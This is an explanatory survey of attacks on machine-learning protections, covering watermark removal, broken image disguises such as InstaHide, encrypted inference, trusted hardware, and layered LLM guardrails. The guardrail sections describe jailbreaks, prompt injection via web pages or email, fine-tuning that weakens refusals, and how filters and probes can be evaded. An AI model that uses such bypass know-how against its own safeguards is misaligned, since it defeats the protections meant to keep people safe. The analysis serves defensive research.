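The first defence came from research on classifiers. An attacker looking for a detector's boundary often submits pictures that no honest user would send, and an ordinary detector answers them. Quiring and colleagues added a second check that compares each submitted picture with ordinary variations of the marked picture, such as compressed, brighter or noisier copies. If the submitted picture is too far from the three nearest variations, the detector gives a random answer that is useless to the attacker.

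Quiring and colleagues ran an established removal attack on 50 marked pictures. Without the extra check, the attack removed every mark. They report that with a well-chosen threshold, the attack removed none, and the check did not reject any of the honest variations held out for testing. With looser thresholds, the attack succeeded on three of the 50 pictures. The tightest threshold they tried rejected 4.47% of the honest variations.

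The attack was not adaptive, however, and Quiring and colleagues note that if the check is very tight, an attacker could exploit its boundary instead. The detector also needs a separate set of variations for each marked picture, so it suits an agency checking copies of a known photograph better than a company screening pictures it has never seen.

The second defence uses an idea from watermarking to protect classifiers. It guards against model extraction, so it supports the comparison between the fields but doesn't directly test adversarial examples. To locate a boundary, an attacker must send many queries close to it, while an honest user's queries mostly fall elsewhere. Watermark researchers had proposed counting the queries that fall within a narrow margin around the boundary. Quiring and colleagues applied this idea to decision trees, models that put each input through a series of simple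 tests until it reaches an end point, called a leaf.

On trees trained on five small datasets, a published extraction attack recovered every leaf using 108 to 9,615 queries. The defended service blocked a user when more than 30% of their queries, averaged over the leaves, fell inside the margin. It stopped the attack after the attacker had recovered 9% to 20% of the leaves. For simulated honest users, the share inside the margin never exceeded 20%, so the service blocked none of them.

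This time the researchers also tested attackers who adapted. One sent 40 random decoys with each real query. Quiring and colleagues' table of results shows that this attacker recovered all of the smallest tree, with 4,412 queries, although their text says it could not extract a whole tree. It recovered between 8% and 48% of the leaves from the other four. An attacker who held half of the training data and used it for the decoys recovered all five trees completely. Counting queries therefore makes extraction harder but does not stop a well-informed attacker.

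A watermark made of planted responses to secret inputs works only if a thief can neither recognise those inputs nor answer them correctly. A good defence against adversarial examples would let the thief do one or the other. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) proves that every classification task allows at least one of three things: a watermark of this kind, a defence against adversarial examples, or a "transferable attack", which produces inputs that look ordinary but fool every defender with a given amount of computing power. The paper also constructs tasks that allow both a watermark and a defence. The result covers only classification and what is possible in principle, but it shows that making models robust can work against an owner who wants to watermark them.

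### Where the comparison weakens

Quiring and colleagues write that a classifier's boundary has to follow its training data, whereas the designer of a watermark can choose one much more freely. They also write that knowledge helps an attacker more against a watermark than against a classifier. An attacker who has all the weights of a classifier still has to find an input that fools it, but one who has a watermark's secret pattern or the unmarked original has, as they put it, already succeeded.

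Attacks on guardrails differ much more from adversarial examples. Rando and colleagues compare early work on misclassified pictures with attacks on language models and conclude that the newer attacks are harder to define, resist and evaluate. An adversarial picture succeeds if the change is within a set bound and the model mislabels the picture, whereas a jailbreak succeeds if the output is harmful, and harm has no formal definition. Counting every input that leads to harmful text as a jailbreak does not work either, because that would include a user asking the model to repeat harmful text they typed in, which reveals no new weakness.

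Jailbreaks also have no natural limit on the attacker's input. Researchers studying image classifiers need to limit how much an attacker may change a picture, because replacing a cat with a dog changes the correct label too. A language model should withhold certain help however it is requested, so the attacker can use any text of any length.

The attacker may even alter the model. In experiments on classifiers, an attacker could know all the weights but not change them, since anyone allowed to retrain a classifier could make it inaccurate. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight language model can retrain it to weaken its refusals, and may not care if it gets worse at everything else. An evaluator must therefore consider changes to the weights as well as to the input, and Rando and colleagues estimate that there are often a thousand times as many weights as input values.

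These differences also make defences harder to build. When changes to a picture are limited in size, developers can search automatically for the worst ones and train the model against them. For some defences, they can prove that no change up to a certain size will alter the label. Text consists of separate units that an attacker can't adjust by tiny amounts, which makes automated search less effective. Rando and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which people found stronger jailbreaks than automated methods did. If developers can't generate the worst attacks, they have to train against the ones they already know.

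Many researchers use another language model to judge the results of their evaluations. Besides the disagreements between graders described earlier, this makes the evaluation circular, because an output filter that resembles the grader can score almost perfectly while missing the same harmful answers that the grader misses. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so other teams may be unable to repeat a test.

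One counterargument is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent, because a language model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context, while a classifier has to output "guacamole" for guacamole and never for a cat. Rando and colleagues answer that avoiding forbidden outputs is hard to define and test, because an attacker can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions. They also concede that the earlier problems may have been simpler only because they were less realistic. They recommend that researchers who want scientific understanding pick narrower problems with formal definitions. Such definitions make progress measurable but don't guarantee it, and by their account even the problem of small changes to pictures remains largely unsolved.

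Guardrails differ from watermarks in most of the ways they differ from classifiers. A watermark detector gives a definite answer, and engineers have standard ways to measure damage to a picture. Removing a watermark from a picture is therefore closer to making an adversarial example than to jailbreaking a chatbot, even though watermarks and guardrails are both protections.

### One photograph, three attacks

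Suppose the news agency from the first section has a photograph of a panda. It publishes a watermarked copy and keeps the original encrypted on a rented server.

In the first attack, someone slightly changes the published copy, and a search engine's classifier labels it "ostrich" although it still shows a panda. This harms people who rely on the label, such as a reader searching for pandas. The agency's watermark may be unaffected, because the attacker was targeting the classifier's decision boundary rather than the watermark detector's.

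The second attacker removes the watermark. The search engine still labels the picture "panda", but the agency's detector outputs "no watermark". If the attacker has completely erased the pattern, that output is correct. It misleads only someone who takes it to mean that the picture did not come from the agency. Removal can thus change the fact that the detector checks, unlike an adversarial example, which changes only the model's answer.

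Decryption does not fit the shared formula. The encrypted file looks like random noise, and a slightly altered version is still noise. To recover the panda, the attacker has to change nearly every value, so looking for the smallest change is pointless. Recovering even a recognisable outline may do harm. The damage is also harder to repair, because the agency can't make a leaked photograph secret again, whereas the search engine can correct a label and the agency can republish a picture with a new mark.

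| | Adversarial example | Attack on a protection |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker alters | The input to a model | The protected content, the request to a guarded model, or the model's weights |
| Which promise fails | The prediction is correct | The content stays secret, its origin stays detectable, or the model withholds certain help |
| Who suffers | Whoever relies on the prediction | The owner, or the people the protection was meant to keep safe |
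| What must stay the same | The correct label, or there is no mistake | Whatever makes the content or the answer useful to the attacker |
| How testers measure success | The share of wrong predictions, or the size of the smallest change that causes one | For a watermark, the detector's output and the quality of the picture; for encryption, the match with the original; for a guardrail, a judgement of the answer |

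The attacks use overlapping techniques, so the second row of the table is the most reliable way to tell them apart. Owners can even use adversarial changes to protect their own pictures, a practice that *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) surveys.

### When the protection is itself a classifier

The distinction is hardest to apply to filters. Biggio and colleagues attacked classifiers that look for malicious software in PDF files. A malicious file that the filter labels harmless is an adversarial example, but it also defeats a protection, since the attacker causes the wrong prediction in order to get past the filter. The attacker can change the file only in ways that keep the malicious code working. Biggio and colleagues make a similar point about spam, where the sender can change only so many words before the message loses its meaning.

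Gilmer and colleagues describe someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past a filter that recognises the original broadcast. The viewers want the stream to get through, and they will accept a cropped picture or a recording of a television screen as long as they can follow the fight. Gilmer and colleagues note that such streams already exist and that the changes are often large and obvious. A filter that withstands every change of up to 8 steps per pixel could still miss these streams, so a good score on the usual test for adversarial examples is weak evidence of how well the filter works.

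Some guardrails use the same arrangement, with a classifier that checks the main model's input or output. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) reports that one such guard let through 75% of attacked inputs, and that retraining, the standard repair for adversarial examples, cut this to about 1% on kinds of attack left out of the training. The attacks did not adapt to the retrained guard, and the figures count the guard's wrong decisions, not how much useful help an attacker would have obtained from the main model.

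Gilmer and colleagues assume that an attacker succeeds by causing a wrong label, but warn that if there is an easier way to reach the same goal, research on adversarial examples may be missing what matters for that system. A protection can fail without any classifier making a mistake. The boxing pirate could move to a website without a filter, someone running an open-weight model could switch off the guard, and a thief who steals the agency's key can read its encrypted photograph.

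Adversarial examples and attacks on protections therefore differ in what the attacker wants and how testers should count success, which is also why NIST classifies attacks by the attacker's objective. They are not divided by technique. When a protection depends on a boundary between two answers, as watermark detectors and filters do, attacks and defences from one field can be used in the other.

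## From 2019: encrypted and disguised training data, and encrypted models

A properly encrypted image looks like random noise, so a hospital that encrypts its scans in the ordinary way can't let anyone train a model on them without handing over the key. Cryptographers had already partly solved this problem when Alani (2019) surveyed the field in *Applications of Machine Learning in Cryptography*. Graepel and colleagues had shown in 2012 how to outsource machine learning on encrypted data, and in 2015 Bost and colleagues classified encrypted medical records. Such methods need far more computation than ordinary training, so other researchers tried to disguise images so that people couldn't tell what they showed but ordinary training software could still learn from them.

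### Encryption and disguise

Standard encryption relies on problems that many people have studied for years without finding a fast solution. The systems for computing on encrypted data described below mostly use a problem called learning with errors, in which an attacker has to find a secret list of numbers from many slightly wrong equations. School algebra would solve the equations if they were exact, but nobody knows an efficient method when they contain random errors and hundreds of unknowns. Nobody has proved that such a method doesn't exist, but finding one that breaks the encryption would be a major mathematical discovery.

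A disguise has no such backing. Its designer invents a transformation, checks that known attacks fail, and hopes that nobody finds a better one.

Wang and Luan divide attacks that recover protected data without the key into four families:

- Key recovery exploits a weak cipher, for instance one with too few keys or with statistical links between the key and the output.
- Statistical reconstruction exploits patterns of the original that remain visible in the protected data.
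- Regeneration uses a generative model's knowledge of what pictures usually look like to fill in what the protection hid. The result may look plausible and still be wrong.
- Leakage attacks exploit the hardware, such as how long a computation takes or which parts of memory it uses, and can succeed even if the cipher itself is sound.

Wang and Luan list homomorphic encryption as a defence alongside ciphers built from neural networks and chaotic formulas, which they recommend partly for their large number of possible keys. But the letter-swapping cipher Shannon analysed also has a huge number of keys, and it can be broken with one short encrypted message. Unless someone shows that breaking these ciphers requires solving a well-studied hard problem, they should be classed as disguises rather than encryption.

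### What InstaHide promised

Huang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *InstaHide*, proposed a disguise for hospitals and others that want to train a shared model without revealing their images. InstaHide blends two private images, x₁ and x₂, with several public ones, p₁, p₂ and so on, and then flips the sign of randomly chosen pixel values. (It first rescales the pixels so that some are negative.) For a blend of k images, the encoded image is

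> x̃ = σ ∘ (λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + λ₃p₁ + … + λₖpₖ₋₂)

The λs are random proportions that add up to 1, σ is a random list of +1s and −1s, and ∘ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. The labels of the private images are blended in the same proportions.

Models could still learn from images encoded with InstaHide. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 89.8% when each encoded image contained six originals, and training took less than 5% longer. Huang and colleagues compared this accuracy with 72% for a method based on differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit what a model can reveal about any one example. The comparison favours InstaHide only on accuracy, since differential privacy has a proven guarantee.

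Huang and colleagues argued that an attacker would have to work out which public images had gone into the blend. If each blend uses four of ten million public images, there are up to 10²⁸ combinations. They linked this search to a known hard problem, but only for the worst possible lists of numbers. Photographs are far more regular, and their evidence for those was that the attacks they tried had failed.

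They also called the random choices a "one-time secret key", after a classical method that hides a message perfectly. But randomly flipping a pixel's sign hides only the sign, since a value of 0.8 becomes either 0.8 or −0.8. Huang and colleagues themselves note that this amounts to keeping only the absolute values. If every pixel were either +1 or −1, the flips would leave only noise.

### The recovery and the reply

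The designers published 5,000 encoded images made from 100 private ones to invite attacks. In *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) recovered nearly identical copies of all 100 originals. They also found that blending in more images would not have helped.

A few weeks later InstaHide won second place in the Bell Labs Prize. In *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place*, Carlini (2020) objected that the designers had never defined what they meant by privacy, so nobody could have proved them wrong until they published the challenge. The designers told him that the prize committee had known about the attack.

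In a revised version of their paper, Huang and colleagues accept that the recoveries were accurate but give reasons why the attack might fail in practice. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of private images, so a large dataset might take too long to attack. The challenge also gave attackers the encoded images themselves. In federated learning, where participants train on their own computers and share only model updates, an eavesdropper would see less. They add that InstaHide was never meant to be as strong as an encryption method such as RSA.

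Carlini replies that this last caveat appeared only after the attack, which he estimates cost less than $20 in rented computing. He and his colleagues also had a second attack, whose running time scales much better and which needs only one encoding of each image, but it requires the public images used in the blends and sometimes fails. They did not test federated learning, so their work does not refute that part of the designers' reply. But Huang and colleagues had originally argued that InstaHide would be safe even if an attacker held every encoded image, so in making that reply they gave up some of their claim.

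Later disguises were also broken. *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation* reports that randomly altering the images before encoding them stops the 2020 attack, but presents another attack that still recovers private images. *NeuraCrypt* (2021) encoded chest X-rays with a secret, randomly generated neural network, and warned that its tests could not prove the method private. In *NeuraCrypt is not private*, Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021) solved NeuraCrypt's public challenge perfectly by improving an attack that was at first only 1% better than guessing.

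### Why useful data gives something away

Carlini, Deng and colleagues also proved limits on every scheme of this kind. For example, if anyone can train a model to detect pneumonia from a hospital's encoded scans, the encoding must reveal which patients have pneumonia. That may be acceptable if the hospital publishes the diagnoses anyway. But if the same encoding also lets models learn the patient's sex, age group and bone density, each model reveals another fact about every patient.

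An attacker who knows enough facts about a scan can identify it. If 20 independent yes-or-no questions each split the scans in half, the chance that two random scans share every answer is about one in a million. Real models make mistakes, but an attacker can make up for them by asking more questions. Carlini and colleagues prove that if an encoding supports enough different tasks with high enough accuracy, an attacker can nearly always tell the encodings of two random images apart.

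They also prove a weaker limit for any useful encoding of a whole dataset, even when two datasets differ in a single example with the same label. In a simplified version of the argument, two datasets of n examples follow opposite rules. An attacker can tell their encodings apart by training a model on each and checking which rule it learned. Because one dataset can be turned into the other by replacing one example at a time, at least one of the n replacements must give the attacker an advantage of about 1/n. For 1,000 images that is roughly one in a thousand. This is small, but cryptographers require an advantage that shrinks much faster as a system grows.

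A hospital could avoid the first problem by designing an encoding for only one question. In the extreme case, it could replace each scan with its diagnosis, which would hide everything else. But doing this automatically would already require an excellent diagnostic model, so there would be nothing left to learn. Carlini and colleagues prove more generally that an encoding for a single task either leaks information about individual images or already contains almost all the information a perfect classifier would give.

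These theorems rule out the kind of guarantee that encryption offers. They do not show that an attacker can reconstruct a recognisable image from every disguise, since telling two encodings apart is much easier than recovering the image behind either one. The evidence for reconstruction comes from the attacks on particular schemes.

### Computing on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption avoids the conflict by keeping the result encrypted too. A server can train or run a model on encrypted data, but only someone with the key can read the output, so the server can't use the model's answers to learn about the data.

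A toy version of a scheme that van Dijk and colleagues published in 2010 shows how this is possible. The secret key is an odd number p, here 101. To encrypt a bit m, which is 0 or 1, the owner picks random numbers r and q and computes

> c = m + 2r + pq

To decrypt, the owner divides c by p and checks whether the remainder is even (0) or odd (1). Two encryptions of 1 might be 712 (with r = 2 and q = 7) and 508 (with r = 1 and q = 5). A server without the key can multiply them to get 361,696. The owner divides this by 101 and gets a remainder of 15, which is odd, so the product decrypts correctly to 1 × 1 = 1.

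The two inputs had remainders of 5 and 3, and multiplying the inputs raised the remainder to 15. If the remainder passes 101, it wraps around and the answer may be wrong. A server can therefore do only a limited number of multiplications before it has to "bootstrap", or refresh the encrypted number without decrypting it. Real systems use much larger numbers. Most recent work on language models uses a scheme called CKKS, which handles long lists of approximate decimals and has its own limit on successive multiplications.

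*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation…* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a server can run a language model on an encrypted prompt. The user's computer turns the prompt into lists of numbers, encrypts them and keeps the secret key. The server runs the model using public keys that let it compute on the encrypted numbers but not decrypt them. The encryption scheme, CKKS, supports only adding, multiplying and rearranging numbers, so the server uses polynomials to approximate other functions, such as square roots. It then returns an encrypted result, which the user decrypts. The server learns the length of the prompt but not its contents.

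This design hides the prompt but leaves the model's weights readable to the server. It also assumes that the server follows the instructions, because the user cannot check that it ran the right model. Because CKKS gives approximate answers, a user who sends decrypted results back to the server may help it recover the key. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, avoid that risk by never having the user return decrypted results.

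Encrypted computation has quickly become faster but is still slow. In September 2026, Fan and colleagues needed 366.4 seconds to run a prompt of 128 tokens (word fragments) through Llama 3 8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on one Nvidia H100 graphics processor. In November, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for the same model and number of private tokens on one H100, and 25.3 seconds on eight.

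Those times cover only reading the prompt. To write an answer, the model must repeatedly choose a token and add it to the text. If the user is to stay offline, the server has to do this while the token stays encrypted. Kanpak and Unat built a system that does so. With GPT-2 small, a 2019 model about a sixtieth the size of Llama 3 8B, it took 4,630 seconds to read the prompt and 544 seconds to write each token. Nearly three quarters of the time per token went to 1,072 bootstraps, which took about 0.37 seconds each.

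### Splitting the data among several parties

Secure multi-party computation keeps data private by dividing it among computers whose operators don't trust each other. Suppose a hospital wants to hide the number 7. It picks a random number from 0 to 99, say 52, and sends it to one server. It sends 55 to another, because 52 + 55 = 107, and the last two digits of 107 are 07. Each share on its own is a random number that reveals nothing about the 7. To add two hidden numbers, each server adds the shares it holds.

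Multiplication requires the servers to communicate. In a common method they prepare in advance shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product ab. To multiply hidden numbers x and y, they reveal only d = x − a and e = y − b, which look random because a and b are. They can then compute shares of the answer from

> xy = ab + db + ea + de

A language model needs billions of multiplications, and functions such as square roots each take several rounds of messages. The method can hide the model's weights from the user as well as the prompt from the company. It fails if the parties pool their shares, and most systems for language models also assume that everyone follows the protocol.

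Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems that use homomorphic encryption, multi-party computation or both. From published measurements, they projected how long a 70-billion-parameter model would take to generate one token. The fastest multi-party system would take about 115 seconds, after the parties had received 1.4 terabytes of prepared random data. Homomorphic encryption alone would take about four hours, or 7.6 minutes per token if 32 requests shared the work. Without protection, generating a token takes tens of milliseconds.

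These projections are order-of-magnitude estimates. Das and colleagues found that only one of 1,891 possible pairs of systems had been tested under conditions similar enough for a direct comparison. They stopped collecting systems in July 2026, before the faster results from Fan's and You's teams. But those teams used a model with eight billion parameters. The largest model that Das and colleagues found under full cryptographic protection had 13 billion, a record set in 2024, while leading public models have more than a trillion.

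### Trusting the processor

A trusted execution environment gives up some of that protection for speed. The processor decrypts the data and computes on it normally, but in an area that the rest of the machine is not supposed to be able to read. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup for AI in which the hardware encrypts the memory with keys that the machine's operating system never has. Before sending anything, the user asks for an attestation, a report on which software is running, signed with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. Nvidia's version extends the protected area to its graphics processors and the links between them, and covers prompts, answers and model weights.

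Many language-model tasks slow down very little in this mode, according to *πCreds* (2026), and many companies already offer it. But the protection has always had gaps. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025) notes that it does not cover flaws in the software inside the protected area and generally does not cover attacks on the hardware.

In 2025 researchers showed that attacks on the hardware are practical. Two of these attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, require attaching a device to a machine's memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both to encryption that always produces the same output for the same data at the same memory address. An attacker can therefore see when data repeats, as in a simple letter-swapping cipher. Fixing this requires changes to the processor. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that manufacturers had accepted the weakness because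 this kind of encryption let them protect terabytes of memory with very little loss of speed.

The damage goes beyond the machine under attack. *πCreds* reports that attackers can extract the key that signs attestations, which makes the attestations worthless. Someone with that key could make an ordinary computer pass for a protected one, because a remote user would see a valid signature.

A user of these systems therefore has to trust whoever guards the building as well as the chip's manufacturer. That may be reasonable for a large cloud company with locked data centres, but less so for an unknown operator who rents out machines at home. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes assuring users that a protected machine is in a data centre. But a secure location doesn't rule out cache attacks, which infer secrets from traces in the processor's short-term memory and can come from software on the same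 machine. *Proof of Cloud* cites a 2025 paper on such attacks against Intel's version of the technology.

| | Whom or what the user has to trust | Are the model's weights hidden? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | The mathematics, and the server to run the right computation | Not from the server in the systems described here | Computing time |
| Multi-party computation | The parties not to pool their shares | They can be | Network traffic and preparation |
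| Trusted execution environment | The manufacturer, the software inside and whoever has physical access | Yes, from the machine's operator | Usually a small slowdown |

### Encrypted models on phones and servers

A company that puts a model on someone else's device has to protect the weights from the device's owner. In *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021), Zhichuang Sun and colleagues examined 46,753 popular Android apps from US and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that used machine learning. Of those, 41% did not protect their models. The researchers could still extract models from 66% of the apps that used encryption or some other protection, without sophisticated methods. Most were commercial products, for tasks such as recognising faces or reading bank cards.

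The rates are five years old, and app developers may protect their models better now. But an app still has to decrypt its model to run it, and the phone's owner controls the phone. Even strong encryption of the stored file doesn't protect the decrypted copy in memory.

On servers, companies can now keep weights inside a trusted execution environment, which protects them from a cloud provider's staff and from other software on the machine. Protecting weights is harder when a company installs its model in a customer's own data centre, because the customer is then both the likely thief and the person with physical access, a combination that chip manufacturers do not promise to protect against. Multi-party computation could hide the weights there, but with the overhead given above. Disguises with less overhead have also done badly here. Das and colleagues cite a 2026 attack that recovered weights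 from a system that hid them by shuffling.

None of these protections prevents model extraction, which requires only the model's answers.

### Pictures that people can see but models can't learn from

Artists and social-media users often want the reverse of what InstaHide offers. They want people to see their pictures but don't want companies to train on them. One approach is to make small changes to the pictures, much like those in adversarial examples, to spoil the training.

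Hanxun Huang, Xingjun Ma and colleagues proposed one version in *Unlearnable Examples* (2021). For each picture x, the researchers chose a change r that reduces in advance the error of a model f with weights θ:

> minimise the error of f_θ(x + r) over both θ and r, with no value in r larger than 8 steps out of 255

The change pushes the model's error close to zero, whereas an adversarial example raises it. The training algorithm therefore has almost nothing left to correct, and the model learns to recognise the added pattern instead of the picture. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from about 95% to 20% or less. The method works poorly if the company also has enough unaltered pictures to train on. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Fu et al., 2022) reports that it is also vulnerable to adversarial training, the standard defence against small changes to pictures.

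Glaze, which Shawn Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago released in 2023, is meant to stop image generators from imitating an artist's style. It alters a picture so that a model detects a different style from the one people see, such as an abstract painting instead of a charcoal portrait. In its developers' tests, which more than 1,000 artists helped judge, Glaze disrupted imitation more than 92% of the time, and more than 85% of the time against countermeasures the developers had anticipated. The same group's Nightshade is meant to damage the model itself. Training on fewer than 100 altered pictures could make a generator produce the wrong thing for a particular word, such as a cat for "dog".

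Other researchers have since defeated both. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested Glaze and two similar tools. They found that simple, widely available image processing was enough to make imitation work again, and confirmed this by asking people to compare the results. Foerster and colleagues reported at a security conference in 2025 that they could recognise Nightshade pictures with 99.98% accuracy and undo much of the effect.

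Glaze's developers updated it after the 2024 study, and they have long warned artists that it is not a permanent solution. Shan told *MIT Technology Review* in 2025 that the tools are a deterrent, meant to create enough obstacles that companies find it easier to deal with artists directly. The tools are a fair defence against a company that scrapes millions of pictures and won't bother to remove the protection, but they offer little against someone determined to copy a particular artist.

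The artist also has to act first. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues made this point about similar tools against facial recognition in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021). Someone who collects altered pictures can keep them until a better method of training or cleaning is available, and an update to Glaze adds no protection to copies already downloaded.

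## From 2022: guardrails on language models and the defences against bypassing them

OpenAI trained ChatGPT to refuse certain requests, and soon after its release in November 2022 users began sharing ways around the refusals, known as jailbreaks. Unlike an artist whose pictures are already online, a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change its guardrails when a new jailbreak appears, because every request passes through its software. Leading developers have since added filters and other checks around their models, in the hope that one guardrail will catch what another misses.

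### What each layer can catch

The first layer of defence is in the model's weights. After a model has learned to continue text, its developers train it further on ratings of its answers, and for some requests the highest-rated answer is a refusal. Refusals trained this way can depend on the whole conversation and need no extra software. But the training only makes refusal more likely, and its effect can weaken as a conversation goes on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers safety tests of the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, notes that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the same conversation.

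Developers can strengthen a model's refusals with written instructions placed before every conversation. Anthropic tested this in seven languages, using single requests that were harmful or clearly against its rules. The instructions from the claude.ai website raised the share of harmless answers from 94.67%, with no instructions, to 99.53%. The grading was strict, and many of the answers that failed discouraged the harmful activity but gave too much practical detail. The instructions also raised the refusal rate on legitimate requests about sensitive subjects from 0% to 0.34%.

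Filters form the second layer. A filter is usually a separate, smaller model that classifies text as acceptable or not. An input filter checks the request before the main model answers, and an output filter checks the answer as the model writes it. Developers can retrain a filter in response to a new jailbreak without changing the main model. However, an input filter runs before the answer exists, and an output filter that checks only the answer has no access to the request, so both can miss an exchange whose harm is clear only when the request and answer are read together.

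A third layer monitors the model's internal activity. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A probe turns them into an estimated probability of harm:

> p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. This calculation is close to the correlation that detects a spread-spectrum watermark, except that the developers find w by training the probe on labelled conversations instead of drawing it at random. The main model computes the activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate filter with four billion parameters would need about eight billion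 operations, or 21,000 times as many.

These three layers check what is in a conversation. Account checks add information about the user, such as a history of blocked requests, and allow a company to ban someone who keeps trying. The last layer is vetted access, in which the company reserves a more helpful version of its model for people and organisations it has approved.

| Layer | What it works from | What it can miss |
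|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The conversation so far | Requests unlike those in the safety training |
| Input and output filters | The text of the request, the answer or both | Harm that does not show in the text the filter checks |
| Probes | The main model's activations | Harmful conversations unlike the probe's training examples |
| Account checks | Identity and activity over time | New or stolen accounts |
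| Vetted access | Evidence of who the user is and what the work is for | Approved users who misuse their access |

Unlike most guardrails, vetted access gives the rightful user something like a key, in the form of an approved account. As with a key, a thief can steal the account or an insider can lend it out.

### Where a bypass acts and why it works

Most published jailbreaks work through the prompt. The attacker is the user and can write anything there, but all the protective layers are still in place, and the attacker has to get past each of them.

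An attack can also come from outside content, such as a web page or an email that the model reads while working for a user. The user may then be the victim, so checking their account does not help. The model has to separate the user's instructions from text that only looks like instructions. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model so far on an external benchmark of these attacks.

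Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own data. An attacker can use this to weaken the model's trained refusals directly, and other customers can weaken them by accident. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data could make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. The company's filters still work after fine-tuning because they are outside the model.

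If the weights are public, an attacker can change the model's refusals and run it without the other layers of protection, because the developer can't enforce any of those layers on a downloaded copy.

Also in 2023, Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt published two explanations of why trained refusals fail. The first is competing objectives. Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse some requests. These aims are usually compatible, but when a prompt brings them into conflict, the model may follow the instruction instead of refusing. The second is that safety training generalises less well than ability. A model learns its abilities from an enormous range of text but its refusals from a much narrower set of examples, so it may be able to answer an unusual kind of request without having learned to refuse it.

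If they are right, making models more capable will not by itself make them safer, and could widen the gap between what a model can answer and what it has learned to refuse. Wei and his co-authors concluded that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect. Some evidence for this comes from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2025. AISI compared models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found almost no relationship, with capability accounting for less than 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI also warns that a strong model can be easier to attack if it can interpret material that a weaker monitor cannot. Probes may be less vulnerable to this because they use the strong model's own activations.

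### Two filters that each miss a tenth

Suppose a company has two filters, A and B, and each misses 10% of jailbreak attempts. The company blocks a request if either filter flags it, so an attempt gets through only if both miss it:

> P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

If the filters' errors are independent, B misses 10% of the attempts that A missed. Out of 1,000 attempts, A lets 100 through and B catches 90 of those, so ten succeed, or 1%. If both filters miss exactly the same attempts, B catches none of the 100, and the company gains nothing by paying for it. Between these cases, the share that gets through is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two filters' misses. A modest correlation of 0.3 raises the share to 3.7%.

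A second filter therefore helps the company more if it makes different mistakes from the first than if it is slightly more accurate but misses the same things. If the company trains both filters on the same examples, starting from similar models, they will probably make many of the same mistakes.

The second filter can also block more requests from honest users. If each filter wrongly flags 1% of ordinary requests, the pair blocks between 1% and 2% of them. The company could instead block a request only when both filters flag it. It would then wrongly block at most 1% of ordinary requests, but between 10% and 20% of jailbreak attempts would get through.

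A low miss rate per attempt also gives limited protection if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 independent attempts will succeed about 63% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker may learn from each refusal or keep running into the same obstacle. Either way, account checks help by limiting how many attempts one person can make.

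### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic published the first large test of this kind of layered defence in January 2025. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained an input filter and an output filter from a "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining school chemistry is permitted, for example, and acquiring restricted chemicals is forbidden. A language model without safety training wrote example requests and answers for each category. The researchers then varied the examples, for instance by translating them, and added attacks generated by another model. Including permitted content trains the filters not to block everything that mentions chemistry.

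The output filter rescores the answer after each token and stops it if the score passes a threshold. Users can start reading before the answer is complete, but the company can't take back what they have already read.

Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks, which work on the great majority of questions in a field, because they thought a novice would need reliable answers at many stages to build a weapon. They illustrated this with a simplified model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. The chance of ten detailed answers in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The calculation assumes that all steps are independent and equally hard, and an attacker might manage with partial answers at some of them.

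The paper's two main evaluations tested different systems. For the first, the researchers invited 405 people to look for universal jailbreaks, and about 183 actively took part. The researchers offered up to $15,000 for a report and paid $95,000 in total. The testers had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They knew the system's architecture, so they met part of the standard for adaptive attackers. For most of the programme, they could also revise a submission once after learning which answers had passed. The best estimate of their total effort is 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

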